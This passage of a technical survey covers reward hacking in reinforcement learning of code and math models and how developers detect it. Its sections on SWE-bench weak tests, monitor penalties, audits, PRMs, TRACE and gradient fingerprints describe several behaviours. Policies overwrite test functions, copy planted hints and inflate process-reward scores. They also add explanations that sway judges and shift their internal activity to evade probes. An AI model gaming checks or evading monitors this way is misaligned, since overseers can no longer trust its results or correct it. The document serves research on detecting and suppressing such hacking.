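In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often the tests for real software tasks accept a wrong patch. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 tasks based on reported problems in 12 Python projects, and R2E-Gym, a larger collection built for training. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass a task's tests but behave incorrectly, then ran the tests on each patch.

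On SWE-bench Verified, this succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5 percent. The first round of attempts succeeded on nine tasks, and later rounds that used information from the failures succeeded on five more. On R2E-Gym, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, or 25 percent.

Both samples are small. Even if they were random, their 95 percent confidence intervals would run from roughly 18 to 42 percent for SWE-bench Verified and from 10 to 50 percent for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench Verified sample also covered only two of the 12 projects. However, a stronger attacker or more attempts could have broken more tasks.

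An attacker that tries to write a wrong patch may find weaknesses in the tests that an ordinary policy never would. To see whether these weaknesses affect ordinary results, Rajan compared 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that humans rated similarly difficult, pass rates were 14.1 points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. This suggests models benefit from weak tests. However, all 134 comparisons use the same 49 tasks, so they are not independent, and the tasks with weak tests may be easier in ways the raters missed.

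In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. Every patch had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the agent dropped to fifth place. The 19.8 percent is a share of passing patches, whereas Rajan's figures are shares of tasks on which some wrong patch can pass. That share equals the share of hacked patches only if the new tests are right.

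### Defective repair tests

New tests are often wrong. Rajan used a language model to write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and a model-based judge to decide whether each test would catch the wrong patch. The judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as fixed. Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests. Six failed on the reference solution, only one worked as intended, and the eighth could not run because of how the existing test file was organized. One defective test covered a Django function that converts special characters into HTML codes, but expected it to convert the codes back.

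Rajan responded by running every new test on the reference solution before showing it to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) were defective because the reference solution failed them. Discarding these tests left only 3 of the 11 tasks fixed, but letting the model try again raised this to 9, at a total cost of $3.60. The judge still decided whether a test would catch the wrong patch, so the count of 9 depends partly on the judge's accuracy.

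Model-written tests can also be too weak. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the median test written by a model before training contained no assertions, so it could not reject a program for giving a wrong answer. After training, the median test contained 11 assertions.

Running a test on the reference solution doesn't show whether the test accepts other correct solutions. According to Wu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, filtering patches with generated tests discarded four-fifths of those that would have passed the benchmark.

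### Why rare solutions suffer most from wrongful rejection

If a test wrongly rejects two of the four genuine solutions in a group of eight, the multiplier on the update falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and the other two still earn a reward. If the group has only one genuine solution, rejecting it eliminates the update if nothing else passes. If an exploit passes, the result is worse, because the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and the genuine solution gets −0.38, so training makes the solution rarer.

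Adding tests increases this risk. If each of a hundred tests has an independent 1 percent chance of rejecting a correct program, together they reject 63 percent of correct programs. A policy that solves a problem in 90 percent of attempts would still have an accepted solution in 96 percent of its groups of eight attempts. For a policy that solves it in 1 percent of attempts, the share of groups with an accepted solution would fall from 7.7 to 2.9 percent.

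Real tests often consistently reject a particular valid approach. If only one rare solution takes that approach, it may never earn a reward. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

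OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. The tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, and checked for functions that the description did not request in 18.8 percent. These rates do not apply to the whole benchmark, because a flawed test can itself make a task look hard. For the same reason, a developer who looks for training problems with low pass rates, where group-relative training can help most, will also collect problems whose tests reject correct answers.

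Checkers that don't use tests can show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

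## Audits of accepted solutions

A defective test can give the wrong result for every program it runs on. An audit checks one accepted rollout at a time, using a method that the developer trusts more than the verifier, such as an expert's reading of the code or a slow but exact check. Each audit gives one correctness label, which, if accurate, halves the number of possible ways to label the accepted rollouts. Moya and colleagues prove that any guarantee against accepted errors requires outside information, and they propose audits as one source of it.

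### How many audits it takes to find an error

If a fraction q of accepted rollouts are errors, n random audits miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one therefore requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

| Hacked share | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |

A developer needs about 3/q audits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hack, where q is the share of accepted solutions that are hacked. A developer who audits 300 accepted solutions and finds no hacks can therefore be 95 percent confident that the hacked share is below 1 percent.

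Auditing only the rollouts that pass saves a lot of work on hard prompts. In the earlier example, the policy produces a genuine solution 1 percent of the time and an exploit 0.1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one exploit requires auditing 2,995 rollouts sampled at random from the full set. Exploits make up about 9 percent of passing rollouts, so auditing 32 of those gives the same chance. The policy must still generate about 2,900 rollouts to obtain 32 passes, but the verifier can sort them with little effort.

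On easy prompts, auditing only accepted solutions saves almost no work. If the policy solves the task 90 percent of the time and uses the exploit 0.1 percent of the time, finding an exploit among the passes takes about 2,700 audits. If half the prompts are like this and half are hard, the hard ones supply only 1.2 percent of passes, so 32 audits drawn from all passes would probably include none from hard prompts. Sampling hard prompts separately is better, especially since GRPO gives their rare passes the most weight.

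Small, regular checks can catch an exploit as it spreads. A developer who audits 30 accepted rollouts every ten steps will audit 600 over a 200-step run. Once 10 percent of accepted rollouts are exploits, the next check has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Estimating that share to within two percentage points takes more work, about 865 audits.

Removing every error takes more auditing than finding one. In the fine-tuning data that Khalifa and colleagues collected for Countdown-Code, about 190 of 15,599 solutions had tampered with the files. About 245 random audits would probably have found one of them, but removing them all required checking every solution, which took little effort because a program could do it. Finding one exploit can therefore be much more useful than one label if it shows the developer what to search for.

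### How accurate the labels must be

When errors are rare, an auditor's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted rollouts are errors, and an auditor catches 95 percent of errors but also flags 5 percent of genuine solutions. It flags 95 errors and 495 genuine solutions, so 16 percent of its flags are correct. On the hard prompt, where the hacked share is 9 percent, about two-thirds of the same auditor's flags would be correct.

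Missed errors are less of a problem for detection, as long as the misses are random. At a hacked share of 1 percent, an auditor that catches half of the errors needs 598 audits to find one, instead of 299. False alarms make the hacked share hard to measure, because the auditor in the example would flag 5 percent of accepted rollouts if none were errors and 5.9 percent if 1 percent were.

A second, more careful check of the flagged rollouts can solve this problem. In the example, an expert would examine 590 rollouts instead of 10,000 and could still confirm 95 of the 100 errors. Without the second check, training could punish several genuine solutions for every exploit.

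### How a label can change the update

A developer can drop a flagged rollout from its group or lower its reward. The table shows the resulting advantages in a group of eight with one genuine solution, one exploit and six failures. The last column shows the exploit's advantage in a group where the other seven rollouts all fail.

| Treatment of the exploit | Genuine solution | Exploit | Each failure | Exploit as the only pass |
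|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its reward of 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Drop it from the group | +2.45 | No update | −0.41 | No update |
| Reduce its reward to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Reduce its reward to −1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | −2.65 |

Dropping the exploit stops the update from reinforcing it but does not make it rarer. A reward of 0 treats it as an ordinary failure, which has no effect when every other attempt in the group has also failed. In such a group, only a reward below 0 pushes the policy away from the exploit. However, if the auditor flagged a rare genuine solution by mistake, the same penalty would give it an advantage of −2.65.

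Penalties can also reduce cheating on tasks outside the training environment. When Khalifa and colleagues used larger penalties in Countdown-Code, their Qwen2.5-7B model's hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode problems.

### Penalties and screening with four monitors

*Steering RL Training*, the 2025 experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite run_tests(), compared two ways of using a monitor that flags exploits during training. The penalty took away the full reward for correctness, and screening dropped flagged rollouts from the update. The researchers tried each method with four types of monitor:

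- the ground truth, taken from the original tests;
- the ground truth with random labels flipped, to give an accuracy of 90 or 70 percent;
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity;
- a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge.

They trained each combination three times. A run failed if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions.

| Monitor | Result with the penalty | Result with screening |
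|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking, no failed runs | 1 of 3 runs failed |
| Judge | No failed runs | 2 of 3 runs failed |

With the ground truth, both methods produced better programmers than training in an environment without the loophole. The researchers could not explain this improvement.

Hacking rose gradually under screening even though the monitor flagged every exploit, probably because the monitor did not flag correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, so training kept reinforcing overwriting. For example, suppose a group of 16 contains one exploit, 12 failures and three correct solutions, one of which also overwrites the tests. Screening removes the exploit, but the correct solution that overwrites the tests still gets an advantage of +2.00. With the penalty, that solution gets +2.08, but the exploit gets −0.48, which discourages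 overwriting.

The penalty did not always work with less accurate monitors. With the ground truth at 90 percent accuracy, one of the three runs failed, and hacking averaged 15 percent. The researchers explain this by comparing average rewards. Every properly formatted response earned 0.5, and a pass earned another 3. A detected exploit therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and an undetected one earned 3.5. With 90 percent detection, the average for an exploit was

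0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than a failed attempt earned. If the monitor catches a fraction d of exploits and a pass is worth R, the penalty must exceed R/d to make hacking worse than failing. Here that means more than 3.33. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the exploit's average reward to −0.1 but would do more harm to any genuine solution that the monitor flagged.

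The judge's results show that false alarms harm learning. During training, the judge caught about 85 to 95 percent of exploits, but its overall accuracy was only about 50 percent. The models it monitored learned much less about programming than those trained with the probe or the ground truth. Across all monitors, lower accuracy was associated with worse programming performance under both screening and the penalty. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did.

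Screening was riskier in other ways. Four of the 15 screening runs ended with hacking above 20 percent, compared with one of the 15 penalty runs, though that difference could be due to chance. In some of the failed screening runs, the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts, so the few exploits it missed had a large influence on the update.

### Longer runs with more seeds

The probe's success did not hold up in a larger study. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in the same environment for 400 steps instead of 200, with ten seeds per condition. They used a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, and trained their main probe on data from other tasks. In most runs, the model learned to hack despite a penalty from the judge or the probe. Programming performance ended up slightly higher than the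 untrained model's with the judge and slightly lower with the probe.

The probe's training data may explain much of the change, because the 2025 probe had learned from examples of the same loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on three unmonitored runs in the environment, it kept hacking from taking over in repeats of those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the policy's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, about as much as it had with the unsuccessful probe. The policy was therefore learning to evade the probe even where hacking had not taken over.

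Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy by randomly flipping ground-truth labels. These monitors matched or outperformed probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training. A monitor with random errors misses every style of exploit equally often, but a judge that is right 90 percent of the time might miss one style every time, and a policy that finds this style earns 3.5 per exploit instead of 0.8. Policies in the study also learned to add explanations that made the judge more likely to accept their exploits. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, but letting the judge reason before answering helped one model and hurt another.

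The advantage of honest attempts over exploits also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wong and colleagues estimate that with a 90 percent accurate random monitor, an honest attempt received an average reward of about 1.25 when exploits began to spread, compared with 0.8 for an exploit. They assume that 35 percent of honest attempts were correct and that the monitor wrongly penalized one attempt in ten. At a solve rate of 20 percent, the same calculation gives 0.8 for an honest attempt, which is no better than an exploit. This helps explain why hacking fell when they added easier problems.

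### Projected audit correction

Penalties and screening affect a rollout's reward or its place in the group. Moya and colleagues instead use audits to change the direction of the update. As before, the pass probability p is the sum of g, the probability of a genuine solution, and h, the probability of an accepted error. Ordinary training follows the gradient ∇p.

Their method, projected audit correction, has three steps:

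1. Audit accepted rollouts, and use the errors found to estimate ∇h, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely.
2. Remove the part of ∇h that lies along ∇p. The remainder, ∇h⊥, is perpendicular to ∇p.
3. Subtract this remainder from the ordinary update, multiplied by a strength λ:

dθ/dt = ∇p − λ∇h⊥

The second step protects genuine solutions. Subtracting all of ∇h would make errors rarer but could also make genuine solutions rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. A correction perpendicular to ∇p does not change the pass probability's current growth rate, so it must add to g whatever it subtracts from h.

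For example, take a policy with two parameters, where ∇g = (0.6, −0.3) and ∇h = (0.4, 0.3). Then ∇p = (1, 0) and ∇h⊥ = (0, 0.3). The table shows how fast each probability changes when λ = 6.

| | No correction | Subtracting all of ∇h | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, p | +1.00 | −1.40 | +1.00 |
| Genuine solutions, g | +0.60 | −0.30 | +1.14 |
| Accepted errors, h | +0.40 | −1.10 | −0.14 |

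A correction of this strength reduces genuine solutions as well as errors if it is applied without the projection. Adding the projection makes genuine solutions grow almost twice as fast as they would with no correction.

### When the correction works

The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors. Accepted errors become rarer if

λ|∇h⊥|² > ∇h · ∇p

which in the example means a λ above 4.4. A weaker correction can still reduce the hacked share while h grows. If ∇h points exactly along ∇p, nothing remains after the projection and no value of λ helps.

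Moya and colleagues' theorem also assumes exact gradients, accurate labels and audits that cover every accepted error the policy can produce. Partial coverage can be enough if the detected errors point the correction in roughly the right direction. As before, the theorem assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work.

If the conditions hold throughout training, the hacked share q at time t has an upper limit:

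q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is the maximum pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward, and κ measures how effective the correction is relative to the hacked share. The effect of the starting share fades, leaving a limit of D/(4λκ). If D = 1 and λκ = 5, the limit is 5 percent. Continuing pressure from the verifier can therefore make some errors persist.

A developer can estimate ∇h without auditing every pass. If each pass has a known chance ρ of an audit, the developer can count each error found 1/ρ times, or four times when a quarter of passes are audited. This estimate is right on average but very noisy for rare exploits. With batches of 256 rollouts, if 0.1 percent of rollouts are exploits and auditors check a quarter of the passes, only about one batch in 16 will contain an audited exploit, and the others will provide no data for the correction.

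The probability of an audit can vary between rollouts, as long as it is known and every pass has some chance of being audited. A developer could therefore audit every lone pass in a group but only a small fraction of passes on easy prompts.

### A test on a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint that ended with the correct pair but was wrong somewhere earlier, so copying the hint passed the verifier without solving the task.

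The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. Reinforcement learning then lasted 20 rounds, with eight responses to each of two prompts per round. The results below are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
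| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all passes audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO and the corrected runs reached almost the same acceptance rate, but GRPO did so by copying hints. Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

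The projection made learning faster but did not improve the final result. With all passes audited, correctness in a separate set of evaluations reached 85.0 percent after five rounds with the projection and 65.6 percent without it. After 20 rounds, the simpler correction scored slightly higher on the test prompts. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using audit labels than for using the projection.

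The conditions favoured audits. Accepted errors already made up 39 percent of responses, so even a few audits found many of them. Nearly all came from one exploit that worked on every prompt, so labels from some prompts helped on the rest. A program supplied the labels without mistakes. The experiment did not test whether the correction can stop an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent of responses, or whether it works better than giving audited errors a reward of zero.

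The number of labels needed could also limit the method. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 51,200 rollouts. If half pass, auditing a quarter of the passes takes 6,400 labels. An automatic check can supply that many, but it would be a lot of work for human experts.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

In arithmetic experiments with planted verifier errors, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals, using it to grade every rollout in those training steps.

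Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps mostly rescued models that would otherwise have stopped improving, such as those rewarded for writing "Certainly", but only slowed the collapse of models rewarded for writing "python". Using it every second step prevented that collapse.

Average pass rates may explain the difference. A wrong answer containing "python" passes in nine steps out of ten under the first schedule and in half the steps under the second. In Egashira and colleagues' other experiments, models did not exploit this trigger when it worked only half the time.

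Most policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so the training steps that used it produced no updates and the policy learned only from the perfect verifier. Correctness recovered even though the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100 percent. A policy can therefore have a high false-positive rate and still give few wrong answers, because the rate measures only the share of wrong answers that pass.

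Training still required many trusted labels. A 500-step run contained 128,000 rollouts, so the perfect verifier graded about 12,800 under the ten-step schedule and 64,000 under the two-step schedule. A developer with a faulty verifier could reduce the number of expensive checks by auditing only the responses the verifier accepts.

### When the auditor has the same blind spots

More audits do not help if the auditor cannot recognize an error. If the auditor accepts every program that uses a particular exploit, 3,000 clean audits provide no evidence that the exploit is absent. The impossibility results then apply to the auditor and the verifier together.

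Training on such an auditor's labels can make the unseen exploit more common. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their monitor recognized only exploits that replaced the test with one that always passes. Before reinforcement learning, 2.0 percent of responses contained such an exploit, and 1.6 percent contained another that removed the rule that each number be used once. Penalizing flagged responses eliminated the first exploit, but the second rose to about 26 percent. A developer relying on the same monitor would have seen no hacking. The researchers chose settings where penalties fail in this way, so the result does not show how often this happens in practice.

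Projected audit correction has the same weakness. If h₁ is the probability of errors that the auditor recognizes and h₂ the probability of those it misses, then p = g + h₁ + h₂. The correction preserves the growth of p while lowering h₁, so it must raise g + h₂. The audit labels don't determine how much of that increase goes to genuine solutions.

A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so two judges built on the same language model may be little better than one. A person reading the code, or a check that uses a different method, is more likely to catch what the first auditor missed. Some of these audits, like held-out tests, should stay out of training.

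Ward and colleagues also tested gradient routing, which confines updates from flagged responses to extra parameters and deletes those parameters after training. This left hacking of every type near zero. The method can fail, however, if what the extra parameters learn from flagged exploits does not carry over to unflagged ones.

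## Signals from the reasoning process

An audit usually judges a finished rollout, but two passing rollouts can also differ in how the policy reached its answer. They can differ in whether each step is valid, how much reasoning the answer needed, what happened inside the network, and what the model wrote about its approach. Any of these differences could distinguish a genuine solution from an exploit.

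Much of the evidence from the reasoning process is already in the training record, so the impossibility proofs of Moya and colleagues apply to it. A process signal becomes informative only when a developer assumes some link between it and correctness, for example that exploits take less reasoning than honest work.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution. It could reject the solution to the octagon problem whose counting errors cancelled out, even though an answer checker would pass it. This assumes the PRM can distinguish a valid step from one that merely looks valid. Its training labels supply the outside information it needs to do so.

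In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced step labels by having a language model check every solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on the labels were slightly worse when the checking model had been shown the correct answer, because it then tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer. Step labels made with an answer key can therefore miss some of the same flawed reasoning that checking only the final answer misses.

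The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, using the PRM in place of an answer key, and tried four ways of turning the PRM's output into an advantage. In the table, y is the PRM's final verdict on the solution (1 or 0), and k is how many of the solution's n steps it marks as correct.

| Method | How the PRM enters the update |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | The reward is y |
| Step average | The reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y |
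| Selective advantage | Uses the verdict-only advantage, but sets it to zero for correct steps in solutions with a negative advantage and for wrong steps in the others |
| Global step reward | Adds 0.8 × the verdict-only advantage to 0.2 × an advantage based on the labels of the current and later steps |

An accurate verdict that rejects a lucky answer changes the advantages just as a stronger test would.

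Policies gamed these scores in several ways. Before the researchers restricted the output format, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to near zero. Under the step average, policies split simple operations into many small steps to raise k/n. The same inflation occurred under selective advantage, where the PRM judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong. Under the global step reward, policies put the whole solution into a single step, which earns 1 if correct, whereas each of ten correct steps earns 0.1.

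Group-relative scoring can make step inflation worse. Suppose all eight solutions in a group fail, and each has four correct steps and one wrong one. Under the step average, each earns 0.32. If one solution splits its four correct steps into 40, it earns 0.39. The difference is small, but dividing by the standard deviation turns it into an advantage of +2.65, the same advantage a lone genuine solution would get. An outcome-only reward would have produced no update from this group.

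With the format rules in place, the best policy trained with the verdict-only reward averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for a policy trained with the answer key. These scores measure only how often answers were correct, so they do not show whether fewer of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

### When style earns the reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With one PRM, from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent.

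The researchers then had a language model rephrase the trained policy's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had been 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57 percent the content component. Accuracy stayed near zero, so this component cannot have been mostly correct reasoning. Some of it may have come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as an elaborate but wrong approach.

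A second PRM, from the Qwen family, scored a solution by its worst step. The policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the sentence makes no mathematical claim, it contains no error, and the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. This PRM had resisted an earlier attack in which researchers searched for token strings that would raise its scores. Testing a PRM on fixed solutions can therefore miss a weakness that training exposes.

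The results of tests on fixed solutions also depend on which changes the tester tries. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a solution or adding redundant phrases hardly changed either PRM's score. But in *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found that adding steps without changing a solution's correctness inflated the Qwen PRM's scores at a rate of 47.6 percent.

Requiring both a pass and a good process score closes the loophole, because an outcome check would have rejected the one-sentence answer. This requirement does not help when an exploit already passes the check, since the policy then needs only to produce reasoning that looks convincing. Gupta and Joshi describe another compromise, which uses a PRM only when every rollout in a group fails. This avoided the hacking seen when the PRM supplied the whole reward, but it provides no information about two rollouts that both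 pass.

### Measuring reasoning effort

Another approach measures how early in its reasoning the policy could already pass. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that assumes an exploit is easier than solving the task. TRACE cuts a response's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and has the verifier check the answer. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning kept.

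For example, two rollouts that both pass might give these results:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Genuine solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the initial policy's average. It needs no labelled examples and uses the faulty verifier's verdicts.

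The researchers tested TRACE with planted loopholes. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier also accepted any negative answer. One code setting included the solution in the prompt, and another accepted any program containing the keyword "else". To label a response that might have used a hint, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded.

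The researchers compared TRACE with language-model judges that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most exploits and most of its flags are correct. For a policy trained with hints on every problem, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a judge with 72 billion parameters. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a judge with 32 billion parameters scored less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the training problems had hints.

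During training, the average TRACE score rose sharply when the policy began to use the hints and stayed flat in a control run without them. Reasoning length and divergence from the reference policy changed similarly in both runs, so neither could be used to detect the hacking. Most of these runs used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. A GRPO run showed the same trend.

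Reading a policy's reasoning can fail to reveal an exploit, as the negative-answer loophole shows. The policy worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end. A judge found almost nothing unusual in the reasoning, but when the policy was forced to answer early, its answers were already negative and passed.

### Genuine solutions that need little reasoning

TRACE measures the share of the reasoning that the model needs rather than its length, so a short solution can still get a low score. If the last line of a three-line proof supplies the deciding step, answers given before that line will fail and the score will be low.

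A genuine solution can score like an exploit if the model finds it almost immediately. A policy asked for 17 × 6 may have the answer before it writes anything, so its written steps only explain that answer. Every early answer then passes, as it would with an exploit. The same can happen on a harder problem if the policy reaches the key idea in its first sentence. Penalizing high scores would therefore discourage the most efficient solutions.

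Successful training could also produce more of these solutions. As a policy becomes reliable at a problem, it may need fewer written steps, which would raise its TRACE score for a legitimate reason. The flat score in the control run suggests that this did not happen there, but only for that model and data set. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that models may also learn to keep reasoning after they have found the answer, which raises the score too. They suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold.

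The opposite error occurs when an exploit requires reasoning. The researchers disguised some hints as calculations with up to three stages, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for an answer of 12. Policies took longer to exploit the more complicated hints but eventually reached almost the same reward. The calculation then appeared in the written reasoning, where the 72-billion-parameter judge could detect it more easily. TRACE and a judge can therefore each detect some exploits that the other misses.

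### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang looked for hacking in the model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding. In one pair, a worker either closes support tickets without fixing the problem, to improve a metric, or fixes the problem properly. They used 60 pairs to calculate the average difference in internal activity between the two versions, which gave them a "shortcut" direction. This direction correctly ordered all of the other 20 pairs.

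In the LeetCode environment where policies could overwrite the test function, a randomly chosen hacking rollout scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen honest one 97 percent of the time. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was between 51 and 57 percent, little better than chance.

Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers a rollout's reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. In the more successful version, a rollout with z above zero receives

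r′ = r × (1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Other rollouts keep their original reward. (The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but every rollout in a group would then have the same score, so the measurement presumably includes the response.)

In this environment, a pass earned 3.5 and an honest failure that compiled earned 0.5. With α = 1, an exploit one standard deviation above the average earns 0.94, which is more than an honest failure, but with α = 2 it earns −1.62. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0 percent at α = 1 and 24.9 percent at α = 2.

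The table compares the method at α = 2 with alternatives. The additive version subtracts an amount proportional to z instead of multiplying the reward. The judge was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which the researchers asked only whether a rollout appeared to exploit the evaluator.

| Training of Phi-4-mini | Hacking rate | LeetCode pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Remove the shortcut direction while generating rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% |
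| Additive Advantage Modification | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from the judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Multiplicative Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No loophole in training | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The multiplicative version also cut hacking from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B, and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B. But every model still hacked far more often than Phi-4-mini and Llama did after training without the loophole.

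Another concern with the formula is that at α = 2, any rollout even slightly above its group's average loses its whole reward. This penalizes genuine solutions too, since some rollouts will usually be above average even in a group with no exploits. However, the method did little harm when training offered no loophole. Phi-4-mini scored 15.0 percent on LeetCode with it and 15.2 percent without it.

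The other problem arises when all eight rollouts in a group use the exploit. Ordinary GRPO would produce no update. If four of the rollouts are one standard deviation above the average shortcut score and four are one below, Advantage Modification gives the first four an advantage of −1 and the others +1. It therefore reinforces exploits with lower shortcut scores. In runs longer than Wu and Tang's 200 steps, this could teach a policy to evade the measurement, as happened with the probes that Wong and colleagues used as penalties.

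### Gradient fingerprints

A rollout's gradient might also reveal an exploit. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hypothesized in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that exploits and genuine solutions produce different kinds of gradient even when their written reasoning looks similar.

A full gradient has as many dimensions as the model has parameters, so the GRIFT method adds small sets of extra parameters to five layers and calculates the gradient for those alone. A random projection compresses the result into a short vector called the fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. To find out which group contains the exploits, an expert examines the 16 responses closest to the centre of each. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the expert, and the researchers did not tell it what the loophole was.

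Those 32 labels are the outside information. The method also assumes that fingerprints differ mainly by whether the solution is an exploit or genuine, rather than by, say, whether the problem is algebra or geometry.

The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and code problems with hints, and on multiple-choice logic questions where a policy could guess the answer. On logic, GRIFT's F1 was about 80 percent, compared with about 60 percent for TRACE and 40 percent for a judge that read the reasoning. On code, GRIFT scored about 80 percent, TRACE 60 percent and the judge 10 percent. On mathematics, GRIFT also detected hacking at the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE reached at most 53 percent.

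GRIFT's performance in mathematics fell once more than 90 percent of responses were exploits, because its clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The same weakness should appear when exploits are rare. If only one accepted response in a thousand is an exploit, the algorithm will probably split the genuine solutions into two groups and put the exploit in one of them. The researchers tested the period when exploits were present but not yet dominant, so they did not measure this case.

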